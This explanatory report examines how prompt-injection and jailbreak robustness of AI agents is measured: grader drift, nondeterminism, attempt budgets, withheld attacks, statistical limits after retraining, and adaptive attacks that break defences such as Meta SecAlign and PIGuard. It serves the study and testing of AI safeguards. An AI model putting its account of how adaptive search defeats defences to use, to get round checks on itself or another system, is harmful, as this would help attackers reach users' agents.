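| Attacks | The developer trains on the ones that work and keeps them secret |
| Attacker model | The developer retrains it against the newest defences |
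| Attempt budget | Testers may raise it as successes become rare |
| Grader | Testers replace it when new attacks expose its mistakes |
| Sampling settings | The new model may not accept them, as GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature |

Retired model snapshots are the best-documented obstacle to repeating published results. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers in computational linguistics, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, about a third of those 20,575 papers relied on at least one model that the company had shut down, and 1,348 had lost every closed model they used. Only 14% of mentions of closed models specified the exact snapshot.

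Providers can retire a model soon after researchers test it. The study *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) used eight model variants, and the provider withdrew four of them a month after the measurements. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found an average of 546 days between a biomedical paper's publication and its model's retirement, among models with a known retirement date. These studies aren't specifically about safety, but safety researchers depend on the same services. Hardening gives a provider another reason to retire an old snapshot, which may still be open to attacks that the new one blocks.

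Retraining the attacker also makes results hard to compare over time. If GPT-Red succeeds more often against next year's model, the model may be weaker or GPT-Red may be stronger. To find out, OpenAI would have to keep the old model and the old attacker, then run both attackers against both models.

Developers have good reasons to revise their tests and graders. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it had updated its tools to keep its tests of longer conversations in line with new threats. But a revised grader can change a score even when the model and its answers stay the same. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's result on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 74.72% to 74.01% because an improved program for detecting cheating had flagged nine more answers. BrowseComp measures capability, but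 an attack success rate depends on its grader in the same way.

### The Perspective API study

Researchers ran into this problem on a larger scale before they began testing agents. Perspective API is a free service that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Many researchers used it to grade language models and counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Its maintainers kept retraining it, did not let users call older versions, and did not announce every update.

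Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the consequences by rescoring old texts with the current service. The texts had not changed, so any difference in scores came from the service. The researchers began with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences that its creators had split into prompts and continuations and scored before September 2020. When they rescored it in February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by nearly half, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

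They then rescored the saved outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. HELM had been running for only about six months, but it had added models at different times, so it was comparing scores from different versions of Perspective. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped from 31st to 34th because other models moved past it, although its share stayed at 10.1%. The least toxic models kept their places near the top.

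The researchers also rescored published methods for making models less toxic. The average toxicity of UDDIA's worst output per prompt fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when rescored only months after publication. The UDDIA paper had taken its rivals' scores from an older paper, so part of its comparison was between two versions of Perspective.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a benchmark keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever a new model is added. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore every model. Rescoring works only if somebody has saved the models' outputs, so red teams have a strong reason to keep theirs. A new grader can reassess a saved response after the provider has retired the snapshot that produced it, although the response can't show how that snapshot would have handled a new attack.

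### Why fixed settings do not give fixed answers

Even if the second team has the same snapshot, attacks and grader, and sets the temperature to zero, the model's answers can still differ, as they did for the border inputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this mainly to the way servers group requests.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, a program may compute (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. A server processes requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. When the batch size changes, the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, may add numbers in a different order. This slightly alters the probabilities of the tokens, which is enough to change which token the model picks when two are almost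 equally likely. The rest of the answer then follows from that choice.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

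Fixing the seed is not enough to repeat a result exactly, because the seed controls only the random choice between tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The number of chips and the numerical precision also affect the results, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). An exact replay therefore requires the same weights and the same serving setup. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repeatability as a tractable engineering problem, so providers could offer it if they accepted the loss of speed.

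The importance of these small differences for safety tests depends on how often they turn a refusal into compliance. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three small open models under different batch conditions. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were grader mistakes, such as treating a reworded refusal as a new decision. When 55 candidate cases were rerun, 22 changed again on a standard server and none did with kernels unaffected by batch size. Across 15 models, the rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39%.

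Effects of this size hardly matter for a system that fails 9% of the time, but they could matter for a failure rate as low as the 0.21% that OpenAI reported for Astra. However, a large commercial model may not vary as much as Kadadekar's small ones.

Ordinary sampling has a larger effect. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, using 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Depending on the model, the grader's label (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) changed at least once for 18–28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5–12%, though Larsen attributes some of those changes to the grader. Kadadekar's manual review suggests that the grader's share could be substantial.

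A team repeating a safety test should compare failure rates over many attempts rather than expect the same outcome on every prompt. It should also allow for chance. If an agent's true failure rate is 9%, a test on 200 fresh scenarios will usually find between 10 and 26 failures, so a team that finds 25 has not refuted a developer's report of 18.

### When attack success rates can be compared

A repetition ends in a comparison of two rates, and so does any claim that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue, what resources they have, and how the testers combine several attempts into one result. Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions:

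- **Conceptual coherence.** The underlying probabilities are ones that it makes sense to compare. A medical researcher would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.
- **Measurement validity.** Each rate accurately measures the probability it is supposed to measure.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example that fails the first condition. An earlier study reported that its jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%. The study sampled 392 responses per request for its own method and selected the one that scored highest for harmfulness, but it sampled only one response per request for the rival. If a harmful response has a 1% chance of appearing on each try, it will appear at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The 89% figure may therefore reflect the number of tries more than a better attack.

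The second condition often fails because of the grader. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. Yet the reported failure rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for example, the grader flags 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of other responses on one system, but 76% and 16% on the other. Reporting the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, so they recommend reporting its errors separately for each system and type of attack.

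Real graders can disagree far more than this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate harmful requests into less common languages. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful. The figure was 2.7% with a language model grader that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Of 50 answers the researchers checked from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with human labels and found that the graders did only slightly better than chance on the kinds of responses that attacks produce.

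An attack success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. But participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for grading. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The published rates for individual models reasonably use all attempts, but counting only submissions would make the same models look about four times as vulnerable.

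Companies also report different quantities. As VentureBeat noted, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a score, where higher is better, for how robust its connectors were to attacks the company already knew about. These figures can't be used to work out which system is safer.

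### Two laboratories with equally robust agents

Suppose two laboratories test equally robust agents. In every scenario, each injection has an independent 2% chance of success. Laboratory A makes one attempt per scenario, and its grader misses a tenth of the real successes but flags no harmless responses. Laboratory B makes ten attempts and counts the scenario as a failure if any attempt succeeds. Its grader catches every real success but also flags 1% of the harmless responses.

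| Attempts per scenario | True rate | With A's grader | With B's grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% | **1.8%** | 3.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.6% | **26.1%** |

A can expect to publish a failure rate of 1.8% and B a rate of 26.1%, so B's agent appears to fail more than fourteen times as often. Most of the gap comes from the difference in the number of attempts. B's grader adds one percentage point to the failure rate with one attempt but almost eight with ten, because it can wrongly record a failure on each attempt.

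If laboratory B saved every response, laboratory A could regrade them, and both could report the rate for first attempts alone. Results from later attempts are harder to make comparable, because if B's attacker used the grader's verdicts to revise its injections, a different grader would have led it to different attacks.

A also could not simply calculate its own rate after ten attempts. That calculation works in the example only because every scenario is equally hard. In a Gray Swan benchmark of Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Testers should therefore measure and publish the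 rate at several attempt budgets, as Nguyen and colleagues also recommend. In their experiments, one jailbreak beat another by 32 percentage points, then lost by 50 after the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

### Withheld attacks

Developers rarely publish attacks that work, because anyone could then use them. Publishing them only after the developer has fixed its own model reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and several families of models, so an attack that one company has blocked may still work on another company's agent.

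Secrecy has a drawback too, because readers can't check the results. If a company publishes only the rate at which attacks succeeded, readers have to trust its choice of attacks, its grader and its arithmetic. They can't tell whether most of the attacks were weak or variations on one idea.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which participants attacked an email assistant. The organizers released the platform, the details of the defences and all the attacks, so anyone can check their results. This was easier than it would be for a company, because the assistant existed for the contest and had no customers to protect. By contrast, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark of 4,700 attacks that its creators planned to keep private and refresh through later contests.

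Dziemian and colleagues published their test kit and 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. They withheld the rest of the attacks from the public. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, received the full data. Gray Swan also offers to run its selection of 2,679 successful attacks on request. The 95 public attacks are relatively safe to release because they fail on the closed models, but for the same reason they can't be used to check those models' scores.

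The best compromise for replays seems to be giving a trusted third party the attacks, the grader, and continued access to the tested snapshot with its safeguards. Without that access, the third party could test only the successor. It should publish its findings, including any failure to reproduce a company's figure. The developer could publish a content hash of the attack file at the time of the test, so that the third party can later confirm it has the same set. Readers would then have to trust the third party instead of the company selling the product. The two institutes are not complete outsiders, since some of their staff co-wrote the contest paper.

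A recurring contest is a better source of fresh attacks than an archive. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan's contest had run six times by August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round, so a lower attack success rate in August than in April could reflect easier scenarios or less skilled participants. Including one unchanged older system in every round would help separate those effects from real progress, as long as its provider keeps it available.

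## How much test evidence carries over to a retrained version

A published attack success rate describes one version of a system, which developers soon replace with a hardened one. The old result's usefulness then depends partly on how much it established about the original version, which is often less than it seems.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose every attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and the outcome of one attack does not affect the next. The chance that an agent withstands *n* attacks in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see no successes can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run very unlikely, which by convention means less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is

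*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

In browser tests of Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With that many scenarios, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 2.3%, so the result is consistent with an agent that never fails or one that fails in one scenario out of 44. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a successful attack.

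The 95% means that if the agent's true rate were higher than 2.3%, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 2.3%. To get that probability, testers need a prior, a statement of what they believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for some time without failing has only a one-half chance of running for as long again without failing. For separate tests, an observer who initially treats every failure rate as equally likely should put the chance of *m* more clean tests after *n* clean ones at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). That gives the agent an even chance of getting through the next 130 scenarios without a failure after 129 clean ones.

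### Attacks chosen by a red team

These calculations assume that the tests are random draws from whatever the system will face in use. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe tests that came close to this, for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The emergencies came from a simulator that could pick a type of accident, such as a pipe break, and then details such as the size and location of the break, all with the frequencies expected in real operation. The software had to handle about 4,600 of these "demands" without failing, which would show with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand.

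Nobody has a list of prompt injections with their expected frequencies. A red team picks attacks it thinks will work and makes variations on the ones that do. The 2.3% limit therefore applies only to further attacks that the same team would produce with the same methods and budget. It also assumes that the scenarios were independent. If all 129 relied on ten ideas, and each idea worked either everywhere or nowhere, the team ran only ten independent tests, and the limit is 26%.

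For the average hostile web page, the true attack success rate is probably lower than the red-team rate, because red-team attacks are harder than the ones users meet. This argument is weaker in general because it treats attacks like loads on a structure, which will survive a light load if it survives a heavy one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent of load. Programs fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so an agent that withstands a sophisticated injection could still obey a crude one in an unusual file format.

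### Why 200 attempts do not always succeed

Repeated attempts at the same scenario are also not independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed. VentureBeat reported that when testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 7.03% chance, 200 attempts would produce at least one success in all but about one in two million scenarios. Anthropic reported at least one success in only 57.5% of the scenarios.

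The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If *pᵢ* is the chance of success per attempt in scenario *i*, the attack success rate per attempt is the average of *pᵢ*, while the success rate per scenario after 200 attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^200. Suppose attacks never work in 42.5% of the scenarios and work 12.2% of the time in the rest. The success rate per attempt is then 7.0%, but the rate per scenario is 57.5%, because 200 attempts will almost certainly break every scenario that can be broken.

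Other mixtures would fit the same two numbers. If each attempt on a scenario has a 1% chance of success, there is a 13% chance that 200 attempts all fail, so some of the unbroken scenarios may not be safe. An adaptive attacker also learns from failed attempts, which changes the odds for later ones.

Because scenarios differ in this way, testers learn much more from adding scenarios than from adding attempts at the same ones. In the simple mixture above, 200 attempts at one scenario give about as much information on the average rate as one attempt at each of 17 scenarios. If scenarios differ enough, ten clean attempts at each of 129 scenarios support a limit little better than the original 2.3%, rather than the 0.23% a tester would get by counting them as 1,290 separate tests.

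### After a failure and a fix

If the reactor software fails during the test and its developers fix the fault, how much more testing does it need? The same question arises in every hardening loop.

One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and give it the same test again. Littlewood and Wright showed that this can be too lenient. It ignores the successes before the failure, which is cautious, but it also ignores the failure itself, and an early failure is a sign of a poor program. They started with all failure rates equally likely and assumed that the fix left the true rate unchanged. A program that fails on its 1,000th demand then needs 5,635 further demands without failure, more than the 4,602 it needed at the start. A program that fails on its 4,602nd demand needs only 2,033 more, because it had a long run of successes before the failure.

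Littlewood and Wright preferred a stricter rule, which requires a high probability that the system will get through a stated number of future demands. They argued that this is what a user or regulator wants to know, whereas 99% confidence in a limit doesn't show how far the limit might be exceeded in the remaining 1% of cases. Under this rule, a failure always makes the next test longer. With a target of a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, the initial test is again 4,602 demands, but a failure on the last one requires 4,627 more.

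Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that neither rule accounts for a fix that makes the program worse. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that the harm from a bad fix has no upper bound, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the fix.

This is a bigger problem for retraining than for ordinary repairs, because a programmer may change only a few lines, while retraining can shift weights throughout the model. Engineers build trust in physical products through a series of small improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini accept that argument only where the parts interact in simple and well-understood ways. They also cite evidence that fixes to some large conventional software systems eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

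### What to do with the old version's record

The strictest policy is to start collecting test evidence from zero after every change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes this position on self-driving cars. It requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software, and that each version undergo some testing on the road. This policy needs no assumption about what the update did. But a developer who retrains often will never accumulate much evidence, and will also discard evidence of failures in earlier versions.

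At the other extreme, the developer can pool the tests of all versions as if they were one system. This is safe only if no update made the system worse.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found a way to carry over part of the evidence. Suppose version A of a self-driving car has covered many miles without a fatal accident, and its maker replaces it with version B. An assessor states a confidence θ that A met an ambitious engineering goal and a confidence φ that B is no worse than A. Many priors are consistent with those two numbers. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in B after the test results are in, so the assessor cannot inflate confidence in B by choosing a favorable prior.

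In their example, the assessor wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor is 90% sure from the outset that A is a hundred times safer than that. Version A then needs 69 million miles without a death. Once it has driven them, the requirement for B depends heavily on φ:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B must drive without a death |
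| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is certain that B is at least as safe as A, the result is the same as pooling their test miles. A 1% doubt adds more than a quarter of the original test's miles to what B needs. If the assessor is only 80% confident, B needs more miles than A did, because the assessor had direct grounds for trusting A but trusts B only by comparison with A.

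Strangely, if φ is less than 100%, extra clean miles for A reduce the number of miles B needs under this method only up to a point, after which they increase it. This happens because, in the worst-case prior, B is worse than A only when A was almost perfect, and a spotless record for A makes that case more probable.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, likewise reject having to count either all of the old evidence or none of it. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. A developer should not apply that ratio to a retrained model, however, because the car in the example stays the same while the weather changes. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

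A developer's beliefs about the old version can be too optimistic as a prior for the new one, even when the new version is certain to be an improvement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, so a developer who feels sure of an improvement cannot assume that reusing the old beliefs is cautious.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose the old system is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 tests or once in 10. The update does nothing in the good case and reduces the failure rate to one in 100 in the bad case, so the new system is never worse. If the new system passes 100 tests, someone who used the old prior would conclude that the bad case is practically impossible, since a system that fails once in 10 tests would hardly ever pass 100, and would expect a failure rate of 0.01%. But the update made the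 bad case harder to detect, because a system that fails once in 100 tests has a 37% chance of passing 100 of them. The bad case still has a probability of 27%, and the expected failure rate is 0.28%.

### What attackers do to the assumptions

All these results come from settings without an opponent. Littlewood and Wright could treat reactor emergencies as independent because they happen far apart in time, and nobody picks the emergencies that the software handles worst. Attackers look for the inputs that an AI system handles worst. Once they find one, they can reuse it and others can copy it, so failures in use will come in clusters.

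The assumption that a new version is "no worse" also becomes much stronger. Suppose ten kinds of attack each succeed 1% of the time. After retraining, nine of them succeed 0.1% of the time and the tenth 5%. If attackers keep using all ten equally, the overall rate falls from 1% to 0.59%, and the update looks like a success. If they all switch to the tenth kind, the rate rises to 5%. φ must therefore be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse against attackers who have had time to adapt to it, and good results on last month's attacks are weak evidence of that.

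Steady improvement across past versions does not guarantee that the next update will also be an improvement. The Decoder reported that Gray Swan's success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Zhao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from this kind of trend in safety decisions about cars. The prediction matters most just after an update, but if that update did harm, the forecast will not reflect it until failures start to appear.

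### A system retrained every week

Suppose a developer retrains an agent every week and tests each version with 500 fresh attacks, none of which succeeds. In the best case for the developer, assume the attacks are independent draws from a fixed population that real attackers also draw from.

If the developer uses only the current week's tests, the limit is always 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or 0.60%. If it pools the tests from every week, the limit keeps falling. To carry over some of the evidence, it has to state how likely it thinks each update is to have made the agent worse. Suppose it allows a 1% chance.

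The developer wants at most a 5% chance of making a false claim, whether because an update made the agent worse or because the tests came out clean by luck. If the claim draws on the latest *m* versions, with *m* − 1 updates between them, the updates account for up to (*m* − 1) percentage points of the 5%. That leaves α = 5% − (*m* − 1)% for lucky test results, and the limit is 1 − α^(1/(500*m*)). With three versions, for example, α is 3% and the limit is 0.23%.

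| Clean weeks so far | Start from zero | Pool everything | Carry over, with 1% doubt per update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 0.30% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 0.60% | 0.20% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 0.60% | 0.12% | 0.18% |
| 52 | 0.60% | 0.01% | 0.18% |

The last column stops improving after five weeks because a sixth version would bring a fifth update, and five updates at 1% doubt each would use up the whole 5% allowance. The developer has to drop the oldest tests as new ones come in, so a year of clean results supports no stronger a claim than the last five weeks do. If the doubt is 5% per update, a single update uses up the allowance, and the developer has to start again from zero after each one.

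Pooling gives a limit of 0.1% after six weeks, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose the fifth update raised the true success rate from almost zero to 0.3%. The resulting sixth version would still have a 22% chance of passing its own 500 tests, and the developer would then announce a limit of 0.1% for an agent whose true rate is three times that.

A developer that starts from zero after each retraining can make a different mistake, publishing only the good weeks. An agent whose true failure rate stays at 0.6% has a 5% chance of a week without failures, and a 93% chance of at least one such week in a year. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) notes more generally that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests, so the claim must also state that no other failures occurred. The developer should therefore publish every week's result.

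A single successful attack raises that week's limit from 0.60% to about 0.95%. Under pooling, it raises the number of tests needed for a limit of one in a thousand from 3,000 to about 4,740, which adds about three and a half weeks of testing. The developer will presumably train the next version to block that attack, but under Littlewood and Wright's cautious assumption, the calculation does not count this as an improvement.

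One advantage of frequent retraining is that each version only has to last a week. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar argument for new aircraft. A regulator can ask for enough evidence to cover the first six months with a small fleet, then count those months of flying as evidence for the next period. But the aircraft type stays the same, whereas the agent's experience belongs to versions that the developer has already replaced. A week can also bring many attacks if many people use the agent. For an observer with no prior opinion, 500 clean tests give only an even chance of getting through the next 501 attacks.

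Even assuming only 1% doubt per update is optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and found that an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 99%, the developer would need 98 harmless updates in a row, which takes nearly two years at one a week. It would also have to know that each update was harmless, which 500 tests per version are too few to establish.

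## Overfitting to the red team's attacks

A developer may be right that its latest update made an agent much more resistant to its red team's attacks, even if the update did little against the different attacks that people outside the company will write. An agent has overfitted to the red team's attacks if retraining protects it much better against attacks like those in its training than against attacks from elsewhere.

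The gap is the success rate of attacks from a source that had no part in the retraining, minus the success rate of new attacks of the kind used in retraining. Some of this gap may have existed before retraining, because the other source may have better attackers. Testers therefore need to measure both rates before and after retraining.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Meta SecAlign, a version of the Llama 3.3 70B model that its makers fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, shows how large the gap can be. Its makers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with a fixed set of injections. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked it with a search program that revised each injection up to 800 times in response to the model's behaviour, and they ran the same tests on the original Llama:

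| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% |

Against the original model, the search's success rate was already 65 percentage points higher than the fixed attack's. Fine-tuning widened the gap to 91 points because it cut the fixed attack's success rate by 30 points and the search's by only four. It also slowed the search down, from a median of 14 queries per successful attack to 37, but the success rate after 800 attempts doesn't reflect this.

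Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences in all against four kinds of attacker: programs that follow the model's gradients, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, search programs, and more than 500 human participants in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two other defences that relied on training, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, failed in every case tested.

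Some of the 12 defences involved no training. Two of them only changed how the prompt presents untrusted text, and their failure rates still rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. People can fit a defence to the attacks they know about just as training can, so a jump like this doesn't prove that a model's weights have overfitted. The comparison with the original Llama is better evidence, because the two models differ only in the fine-tuning.

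### Leaked test items and weak attackers

A low attack success rate can mislead in two other ways, which need different remedies.

If the test items were in the training data, the model may have memorized them. Writing new items of the same kind removes this advantage, but a model overfitted to that kind of attack will block the new items too and fail only on a different kind. *TRACER* (2026), a training method against indirect injection, was tested on tasks and wordings absent from training, so memorized strings can't explain its gains. But the training and test attacks came from the same families, so the paper limits its claim to "known or family-matched attacks".

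A tester can't separate the two explanations without new test items of the same kind as the old ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that filter harmful requests on 145 newly written prompts. Performance dropped, and the paper concluded that the cause could be contaminated training data, overfitting to prompt styles, or real differences in ability.

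A weak attacker has a low success rate against almost any system, whether or not the system was trained against attacks. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the fixed AgentDojo attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. (OpenAI may have trained that model on similar attacks, so some overfitting is possible even here.) The remedy for a weak attacker is a better one, whereas overfitting calls for a different attacker, which need not be better on average.

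*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On average across defences, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. On a Llama model, the increase was 11.5 percentage points.

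The Qwen figures probably overstate the effect of adaptation. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 because they take a lot of resources. They chose those 40 because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. The undefended model's worst result also rose, from about 46% to at least 57.5%, even though it has no defence that could have overfit.

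Their averages across attacks are more informative, because on the undefended model the two tests came out about equally hard:

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Five fixed attacks | Six adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Meta SecAlign's training method | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA, the researchers' own method | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard, which was trained on known injections, blocked nine-tenths of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have worked but gave no measurable protection against adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign's method kept much of its benefit against adaptive attacks in this test, but not in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, so the gap between its protection against fixed and adaptive attacks depends on the model and the attackers. RETA shows no such gap, but under adaptive attack its agent completed the user's task only 55.8% of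 the time, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign's agent.

### The developer's argument

A developer that trains against its own automated attacker might defend its safety claim like this:

1. Our attacker is stronger than the people who will attack the system from outside.
2. The retrained system resists our attacker.
3. Therefore the system resists outside attackers.

OpenAI makes a more cautious version of this case for the Atlas loop. It claims that its advantages improve its odds of finding attacks first and make attacks more expensive, but it doesn't claim that nobody else will succeed.

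The conclusion follows if "stronger" means that the developer's attacker finds every attack an outsider could find. But developers can only measure whether their attacker has a higher success rate, which is a much weaker condition. For example, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. Since GPT-Red failed in 16% of scenarios, the humans' successes could all have been among those failures. That is unlikely, but the success rates alone can't rule it out.

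Even if both attackers succeed in the same scenario, they may use different inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) makes this distinction for filters and other safeguards, which may stop one prompt but admit a very different one that produces the same harmful behaviour. Similarly, training a model to resist the inputs GPT-Red uses to obtain a bank transfer might leave it vulnerable to the inputs a person would use.

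### Whether insiders have the stronger attacker

Insiders have real advantages. Besides seeing the agent's private reasoning, OpenAI says it has full access to its models, knows its own defences and has the computing power to run long searches. Its attacker is a language model, so the attacker also improves as the company's models improve.

The defenders' advantage could grow if they alone could use the best models to construct injections, because outsiders would have to use weaker ones. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *SecPO* that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help with this, although some Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models still do.

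For now, outsiders can search extensively for attacks with little money. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the search attack of Nasr and colleagues with cheaper models, and running it at full budget on 80 AgentDojo cases cost less than $200. The developer also has to stop searching at some point and release the system, and outsiders can then study the finished defence until the next update. A faster hardening loop shortens that period, which is a good reason to use one, but it doesn't make the developer's attacker stronger.

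The more basic difficulty is that attackers can't be ranked on one scale. Alotaibi and Ahmed put a guard model, which classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, around a small open model called Vicuna. A genetic search, which combines and mutates promising prompts, got 3% of its attacks past the guard. An attacker model that rewrites its own prompts got 19% past it with a thirtieth of the search budget. Someone who tested only with the larger-budget attack would have underestimated how often the guard could be bypassed.

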